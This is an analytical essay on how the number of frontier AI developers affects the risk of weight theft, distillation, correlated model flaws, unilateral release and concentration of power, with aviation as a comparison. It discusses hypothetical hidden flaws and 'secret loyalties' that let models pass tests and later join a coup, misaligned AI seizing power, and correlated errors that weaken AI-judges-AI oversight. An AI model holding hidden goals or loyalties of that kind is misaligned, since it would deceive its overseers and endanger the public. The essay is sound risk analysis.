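A merged developer is therefore safer than three separate ones only if its own risk stays below 27 percent. That is harder if thieves concentrate their efforts on it. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has three teams of hackers, each with a 10 percent chance of breaking into whichever developer it attacks. Before the merger, each team attacks a different company. Afterwards, all three attack the merged one, and if their chances remain independent, the risk is still 27 percent. The merger then helps only if the new company defends itself better than the old ones did.

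The number of developers also matters little against an attacker who nearly always succeeds. If the attacker has a 90 percent chance of success against each developer, going from three developers to one lowers the risk of at least one theft only from 99.9 to 90 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the risk falls from 88 to 50 percent.

Developers also differ in how secure they are. If three companies have theft risks of 2, 5 and 30 percent, the chance of at least one theft is 35 percent. Merging the two most secure companies would lower that only to 31 percent, even if the merged company were as secure as the better of the two. Reducing the least secure company's risk to 5 percent would instead lower the chance to 12 percent. A minimum security standard could therefore do more than a merger, at least if the least secure company's model is as good as the others.

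The number of places that hold a model's weights may matter more than the number of developers. Developers rent computing from cloud providers, whose data centers then hold copies of the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies, which would have to include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining a model's weights to a few physical locations. If each location carries an independent 3 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 17 percent for three developers with two locations each and 26 percent for one developer with ten.

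Shared suppliers also make the developers' risks less independent. If one flaw in shared software would expose all three developers, their total risk is closer to 10 percent than to 27, and a merger would reduce it less.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss the most extreme merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They ask what would happen if Western countries combined all their AGI development in a single project, and they give two reasons to expect better security:

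- A single project would have a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect.
- It would have more money for security than any one company and would probably work closely with the US government, which could give it the strongest protection available.

But the project might provoke stronger attacks. A rival state that saw the West pool its efforts could conclude that it had to steal the result or lose the race. It might also attack sooner, before the project's defenses were ready, though an early theft would yield a weaker model.

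The attack surface might not shrink either, because part of it depends on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. If three developers each give access to 300 people, the chance of at least one theft is about 9 percent. Merging the developers doesn't change that if the same 900 people keep access, and the chance rises to about 18 percent if the number with access grows to 2,000. A merger that only combined existing staff should still help somewhat, because there would be one set of software to check instead of three.

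Hadshar and Davidson also note that the government could protect several companies, or force them to protect themselves. Research could make strong security cheaper for everyone. An essay for IFP, a think tank, proposes a national effort to reach level 5, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what an AI data center would need to reach it. Once someone has designed such a data center, three developers can use the design as easily as one, though each would still have to pay for its own guards and hardware.

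Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and that it isn't clear which effect is larger. They think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to get past better defenses and the strongest motive to try. The arithmetic supports this, because cutting the number of targets does little against an attacker who would probably succeed anyway.

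### How secure developers are now

Two people familiar with security reviews told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

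Anthropic's own documents suggest much the same level, though. Its earlier policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, along with state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The August risk report still doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through previously unknown software flaws. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can stop either group. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, but redacts its caveats about six of them.

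As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of theft of model weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. They also found that some developers had made no public security commitments.

Less serious breaches have continued. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data suppliers had obtained a key to its models. The key had worked for about two weeks on Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic found out from an outside tip and that nobody took any weights. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security company, used an Anthropic model to help them break into OpenAI,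 according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. If small teams can now do this, level 3 may soon be too weak to stop even criminals.

Merging two companies at security level 3 wouldn't produce one at level 5. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. Until developers have it, the number of developers probably makes little difference to whether China could steal a frontier model. The number matters more for thieves whom the defenses usually stop.

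Competition may be one reason security is weak. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that developers' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risks. Anthropic recently delayed training partly to secure its weights, and a company in a close race has a reason to avoid such delays. But most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, so a monopolist could underspend on security too.

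### Copying without stealing

Competitors can copy much of what a model can do without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the US Senate that distillation is often legitimate. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. American developers object when rivals get around access restrictions to distill their models.

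In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. In April, the White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies generally, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies. MeriTalk reports that the targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

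Distillation may have eliminated much of the American developers' lead. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that US models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut this to four to six months. His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Chinese developers' own research presumably accounts for some of the change, and his figures don't separate the two causes. Like stolen models, distilled ones are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* points out.

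Having fewer developers doesn't prevent distillation, because even a monopolist has to let customers use its model. The number of developers matters more when they try to limit access. If three companies have similar models and two of them sell only to trusted partners, a copier can still distill the third company's model. A monopolist could restrict access without losing customers to a rival, while several developers would have to agree to restrict access together.

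Having fewer developers would also make copiers easier to detect. If someone spreads a million suspicious requests evenly across four companies, each company sees only 250,000 of them. The companies could compare account details and network addresses, but Meserole said that members of his forum "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. They have been cautious even about discussing how to identify copying. A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect this kind of cooperation from antitrust claims. The forum also has only six members, and Musk's company isn't one of them.

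A developer acting alone has to block almost all of a copier's exchanges with its model. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they clearly improve a model's performance on high-risk tasks. If Anthropic had blocked 99.9 percent of those 16 million exchanges, 16,000 would still have got through. With Fable 5, the company began replacing some of the model's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases, which are less useful for training. In Anthropic's tests this reduced what a copier gained in coding and hacking, but the company calls its defenses "not yet highly robust". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says Moonshot AI distilled Fable anyway to build its Kimi K3 model.

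A developer can prevent outsiders from distilling a model by not releasing it, because they then can't query it, but they could still steal its weights. Anthropic expects the temptation to steal weights to grow as it blocks other ways to access its models.

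## Do more developers contain a flawed system or add chances of failure?

A developer can lose control of a model even if no one steals it. It might train a model with a serious flaw, such as a hidden tendency to work against people, and deploy it before noticing the flaw. Having more developers could increase or reduce this danger.

On one view, building a new AI system is like drawing a ball from an urn where most balls are harmless but any one of a few would be disastrous. More developers draw more balls, so the danger grows even if none of them rushes. On the opposing view, developers can protect against each other's failures. If they use different methods, they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and their sound systems can help detect, replace or stop a flawed one.

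### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named these two situations. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. With a best-shot good, only the best contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough. In the urn argument, safety is a weakest-link good, and in the safety-net argument it is closer to a best-shot good.

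Suppose four systems each have a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent. If one flawed system is enough to cause a disaster, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. If a disaster requires all four to fail, the risk is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If the systems are instead so alike that either all of them have the flaw or none does, the risk is 5 percent in both cases, the same as for a single system.

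Real systems are probably somewhere in between. The middle row of this table assumes that one percentage point of each system's risk comes from a flaw that all four share, and that the rest is independent:

| Flaws | Risk if one flawed system is enough | Risk if all four must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Partly shared | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

This small overlap hardly changes the risk in the urn argument, but it multiplies the risk in the safety-net argument by 1,600. Having several developers is a much weaker protection if they share even a few flaws.

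Sound systems might also stop some flawed ones and miss others. Suppose they stop each flawed system with probability k, while nothing stops a lone developer's flawed system. If flaws are independent, having n developers is safer than having one only when k is above roughly 1 − 1/n, which is 50 percent for two developers, 75 percent for four and 89 percent for nine.

Whether containment could work that often depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Supporters of the urn argument think attacking is much easier. An engineered virus, for example, could spread before anyone had made enough vaccine, so having built a safe system three months earlier might not help much. Opponents reply that one careful developer could help in other ways, such as sharing a reliable method for making AI safe or proving that the usual training methods are dangerous. This reply is more plausible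 for today's models than for systems that could design weapons capable of killing everyone.

The urn argument also depends on the number of systems, not the number of companies. A monopolist that trains four new models draws four balls. Shutting down its rivals helps only if the industry then trains fewer new models or checks each one more carefully.

The two kinds of good also give people different reasons to make an effort. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's distinction to computer systems that several people maintain. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person. Adding people makes the system less reliable if some find it harder to be careful than others, because the least careful of ten people is usually less careful than the least careful of three. If they are all alike, adding more makes no difference.

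In the best-shot case, one person does all the work and the others rely on it. AI developers might likewise each rely on someone else to build defenses against a rogue system. For weakest-link problems, Varian found that making people pay for any harm they cause isn't enough. A court should set a required level of care and charge those who fall short of it, which is close to a minimum safety standard for every developer.

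### When one developer can decide for everyone

A group can do something harmful even if all its members mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actions that any member can take alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member goes ahead if they estimate that the action would do good. If it would do harm, one member who is too optimistic is enough for it to happen, and a larger group is more likely to include one. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought that a few could do little harm, did so, and they became a national pest.

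In the paper's model, each member's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, typically of about one unit. If the true value is −1, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is 40 percent with three members, 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. If the five took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance would fall to 3 percent.

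The curse applies well to open-weight release, because one developer can publish a dangerous model and nobody can recall it. It is milder for closed models, which their developers can withdraw. It is also weaker if developers tend to misjudge risks in the same way, since a second developer is then less likely to approve something that the first rejected. The curse arises even when developers are not self-interested, so commercial pressure would add to the risk.

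The curse can also work in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, because any one member can block it. A slowdown that required every developer's consent would be harder to start with nine developers than with three.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share information, vote, or set a high threshold of estimated benefit for acting alone. Under their assumptions, that threshold should be 0.54 in a group of two and 1 in a group of four. Voting is easier in a small industry, where the developers know who the others are.

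*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such people may have done more good than harm overall, partly because society used to discourage independent action too strongly. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access would probably have voted against it. A larger group of AI developers is more likely to include one that releases something dangerous, but also one that publishes a warning the others would have withheld.

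### How alike today's models are

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 open models tested on another set of questions, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

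Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When a model from Google and one from the startup Writer both erred, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Counting companies can therefore overstate the number of independent systems.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, after allowing for the fact that good models agree more often because they are right more often. This is a problem for developers that use one model to check another. In one test, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent, but the two had scored 41 and 51 percent on multiple-choice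 versions of the questions. Judges generally favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, including models from other families.

Newer models show some of the same overlap. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models and found that GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared more errors than the difficulty of the questions could explain. Shared training data, similar methods and distillation are possible causes, but the study couldn't separate them. When three models judged answers together, giving less weight to similar models raised accuracy from 84.7 percent under a simple majority vote to 88.2 percent, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1 percent.

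In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that level, averaging all three is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. At 0.2, averaging three people is equivalent to averaging about 2.1 independent forecasts. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research, and some events surprise even independent forecasters.

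The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. A cluster of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. But when *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) used seven models as traders in a financial market, the more capable ones again behaved more alike.

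None of these studies tested for flaws that could cause a catastrophe. Two models can give the same wrong answer about biology without sharing a hidden goal. Still, if similar data and training methods produce similar mistakes on exams, they could also produce similar flaws that are harder to find. Even a small overlap in flaws weakens the protection that multiple developers provide, so it would be unwise to treat the three leading developers as three independent safeguards.

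### Many users of one model

Similarity matters to users as well, because a single model can make the same mistake for thousands of organizations. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether systems with common components tend to fail the same people. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 1 percent, wrongful rejection by all three is ten times as common as it would be by chance.

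In the experiments, sharing training data reliably concentrated failures on the same people. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. Adjusting the whole model made failures overlap less than training only a simple final layer on top of it. Companies that buy the same model may therefore keep some independence if they adapt it thoroughly.

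Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the agreement between models was error.

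A shared model can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns hiring from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next person on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own recruiter would have given an independent opinion. Each firm can do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both can end up with worse hires on average than if they had both used their recruiters.

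The loss has a limit, though. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the model to any number of firms and proves that the total value of their hires is always at least half of the best possible total. This holds if each ranking is more likely than not to put the better of two candidates first. With badly biased rankings, the loss has no such limit. The result is reassuring for hiring, but it doesn't apply to disasters, because a hire in this model can't be worse than no hire.

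*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors doesn't help if they all build on the same model. But one repair to a shared model can reach everyone who uses it.

### Failing at the same time

Computer security researchers had a similar debate about Microsoft. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that Windows had become a monoculture. Nearly all personal computers ran it, so one virus could spread through nearly all of them. A mix of operating systems would have more flaws in total, but each flaw would expose fewer machines.

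A company can cause a widespread failure without dominating its market. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but customers had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a few customers first, a precaution that a monopolist could also take.

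Adding AI providers can make a total outage less likely, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average user's downtime. If every provider is down 1 percent of the time, the average user loses service 1 percent of the time whether there is one provider or four. But if four providers fail independently, they are all down together only one hundred-millionth of the time. Avoiding simultaneous outages matters most where users can switch quickly or where a total failure would be much worse than several partial ones.

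Switching also requires spare capacity. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down, and Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity had problems the same morning, possibly because ChatGPT's users had rushed to them. One estimate for September 2026 puts ChatGPT's share of chatbot sessions at 81 percent. If that estimate is right, the five rivals it includes would need to handle more than five times their usual traffic to replace ChatGPT.

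Providers may also share a single point of failure, such as a common supplier, whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. A customer that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) warns that the infrastructure behind AI models is even more concentrated than the models themselves, and that individual firms can't see how many others share their dependence.

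Leading developers also depend on the same chip manufacturer. Nvidia and Google design competing AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones for both. If its factories stopped, every leading developer would struggle to expand. Existing models would keep running, however, and slower progress at the frontier might give safety research more time.

Shared data and training methods are a bigger concern for loss of control, because they could give every developer's models the same hidden flaw. Similarity also encourages premature release in Choi and colleagues' model. An additional developer therefore offers the most protection if it trains its models differently from the others, even if it rents the same cloud. A developer that mainly distills a rival's model offers much less, because its own model probably inherits many of the original's flaws.

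## Does having few developers concentrate power?

AI can also do great harm when it works as intended, if the people who control it want to seize power. Power concentration means a small group gains control over decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. Dominating a market doesn't normally give a company that kind of power, because courts and legislators can still restrain it. AI might be different because it could replace the people whose cooperation rulers now need.

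### How control of AI could become control of a country

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force. Lawmakers entered the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after it began.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways it could happen:

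- **Replacing staff.** Leaders who break the law need soldiers, police and officials to obey them. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only the head of the institution, nobody would be left to refuse. Institutions could get to this point without anyone planning a coup, because each replacement might save money or make an army stronger.
- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI project could train its models to serve them in secret. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later join a coup. Once AI systems build their own successors, a disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on.
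- **Exclusive access.** Executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for safety reasons, but any such restriction also gives a few people abilities that others lack.

These risks could combine. An executive with sole access to a very strong model could use it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which the government might then buy to replace military staff.

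AI already does much of the work at one developer. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers still direct that work, so they can object to it, whereas the coup scenarios require AI that can work without them.

Coup plotters also need AI that stays loyal. One commenter on the coup paper argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use people to control it. This risk should deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones would endanger everyone else too.

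### One Western project or several

Besides security, Hadshar and Davidson consider how a single Western AGI project would affect racing and the concentration of power.

Merging Western companies into one project would end the race between them, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams within the project could still compete, regulation could slow down separate companies without a merger, and rival companies have some reason to compete on safety too.

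Pooling all Western chips in one project might give the United States a longer lead over China, which it could use to slow down later. But China might pool its own chips in response or blockade Taiwan to slow the project, and bureaucracy could slow it too. If the government had set up the project to beat China, it might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. They argue that it would remove rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, including secret loyalties. Without competition, the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also become closer to the government, since a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

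They conclude that centralizing is probably bad on balance because of this concentration of power, but they stress their uncertainty. The conclusion depends partly on the size of the other risks, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The project would be worthwhile only if the takeover risk were above 25 percent. At 10 percent, it would remove two percentage points of risk and add five.

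Someone who accepts Gan's 75 percent baseline could therefore reasonably favor a merger. But the example assumes that a merger makes an AI takeover less likely, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt it would reduce the risk much, because China would probably speed up. They acknowledge they could be wrong. For instance, regulation might fail to slow a race between companies, or the government might be able to secure one project but not several.

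Hadshar and Davidson aren't convinced by those who think a single project is inevitable and that the West should therefore start designing a good one now. Rising training costs should reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, as Goldstein and Salib also argue. Governments can also work with several companies at once, as they do with defense contractors.

### Building checks into a single project

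Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project's power could be limited if it only trained and safety-tested models, while several private companies adapted them and sold access. Rules could also stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. They worry that the project could ignore such rules once it was powerful enough. A monopoly keeps its promises only as long as someone forces it to, because, unlike a company with competitors, it doesn't have to keep selling good products to survive.

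Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes checks that would be harder to ignore. It models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its allies set up in 1964. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

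The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. The other members couldn't act without the United States, because together they would have only 48 percent of the votes.

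The project would also have physical safeguards. Half of its data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. But a data center normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so officials who controlled the American data centers might be able to copy the weights while the model was running. They might also be able to disable the kill switches.

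The proposal tentatively favors this international project over both a purely American one and regulated private companies. This preference is quite different from Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, although Forethought published both. In the international project, governments that distrust each other would provide the check that competing companies provide now. The proposal still counts concentration of power among the project's main drawbacks compared with private development.

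### How many developers are enough?

Rivals can check a developer only if they are strong enough to resist it and willing to do so. Suppose any group with more than half of the world's frontier AI could overpower the rest, and each developer's leaders have an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to try. With one developer, the risk that a willing group has enough AI is 10 percent. With three equal developers, any two could overpower the third, and the risk is 2.8 percent. The risk falls to 0.9 percent with five equal developers and 0.09 percent with nine.

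In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first few rivals, and collusion would weaken that benefit. Four AI leaders endorsed a slowdown within a day. A small group could also agree on something much worse, though its members would have to keep the plan secret from their staff.

The number of developers matters much less if one is far ahead. Suppose four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the world's frontier AI. The largest can't overpower the other three combined. But if its systems improve themselves so fast that its strength doubles every three months, while its rivals' strength doubles every six, it will be stronger than all of them together in less than four months. The same would be true if its rivals were 30 companies instead of three.

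Limiting how far one developer can get ahead would help more. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could also be required to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much "effective" computing as its best, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. With training budgets tripling yearly and the computing needed for a given level of performance halving every eight months, a tenfold gap is about 13 months of progress. The leading companies are much closer than that today, so selling weights would matter only if one of them pulled well ahead. Selling weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

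Having several developers is a weaker check on a government, which may need only one of them to cooperate. If each developer has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing an abusive order, the chance that all of the government's suppliers refuse falls from 50 percent with one supplier to 12.5 percent with three. A government could also compel all of them by law.

### When the Pentagon punished a refusal

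Anthropic let the US military use Claude, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On March 3 he designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

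If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have mattered more, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to take control of the company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Other developers will presumably consider that before refusing anything similar.

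Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology industry association that criticizes the ruling. The majority held that a company's actions matter, whatever its motives. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that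 the department considers unreasonable.

The majority also worried about concentrated power. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A company that could alter or disable an army's AI could block an elected government's military decisions. Anthropic's supporters can reply that the government knew about the restrictions and was free to buy elsewhere.

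Courts do check the executive, but slowly. Lin's ruling came almost six months after the designation, and one leading American developer is rarely that far ahead of another. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

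### Boards and staff

A company's board and employees can also restrain its leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had more leverage than the board, but they would have had much less if AI had been doing most of their work.

Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, gives ordinary shareholders almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which these four matter most:

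| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | At most 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' share also decides who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. Public shareholders can affect the result only if the founders are deadlocked, in which case the founders' share follows the split in the public vote. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiration date.

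This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster. It also prevents investors from removing founders who abuse their power, so that job would fall mainly to the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, described its members as experts in AI and ethics. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and a fifth seat is empty. The trustees can change the board, but they would first have to find out that something was wrong.

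### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give up power to AI itself. Mills (2026) started the dispute by reporting, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

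Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should often have more freedom in particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject.

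Amodei's distinction may be hard to maintain because governing consists largely of tasks. A country could keep its elections and ministers while AI took over the work of its soldiers, tax inspectors and clerks one job at a time. If one company supplied all that AI, a single hidden loyalty could affect every department. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

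## What do airlines and aircraft makers show?

Frontier AI is too new to show how the number of competitors affects safety over decades. Commercial aviation has a much longer record and includes two very different markets. Many airlines fly within the United States, although the four largest carried 76 percent of domestic passengers in early 2024, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation* (2025). Large passenger jets come almost entirely from two companies, Boeing and Airbus.

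### Profits and accidents

Competition might make flying more dangerous if it lowers profits and airlines respond by spending less on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before, so that losses caused by those accidents would not affect the margin.

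Her model treats accidents as random events whose expected number is

departures × exp(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and the year. Rose estimated b at −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, had about 7 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, so it probably doesn't just reflect managers who are good at both profits and safety.

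Small and midsize airlines seemed to account for most of the effect. Rose found no clear link for the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, though her data couldn't rule out that the effect was the same for airlines of every size. She suggested that the largest airlines might have more money or face closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The leading AI developers also have a lot of money, but no regulator watches them as closely as the FAA watches the largest airlines.

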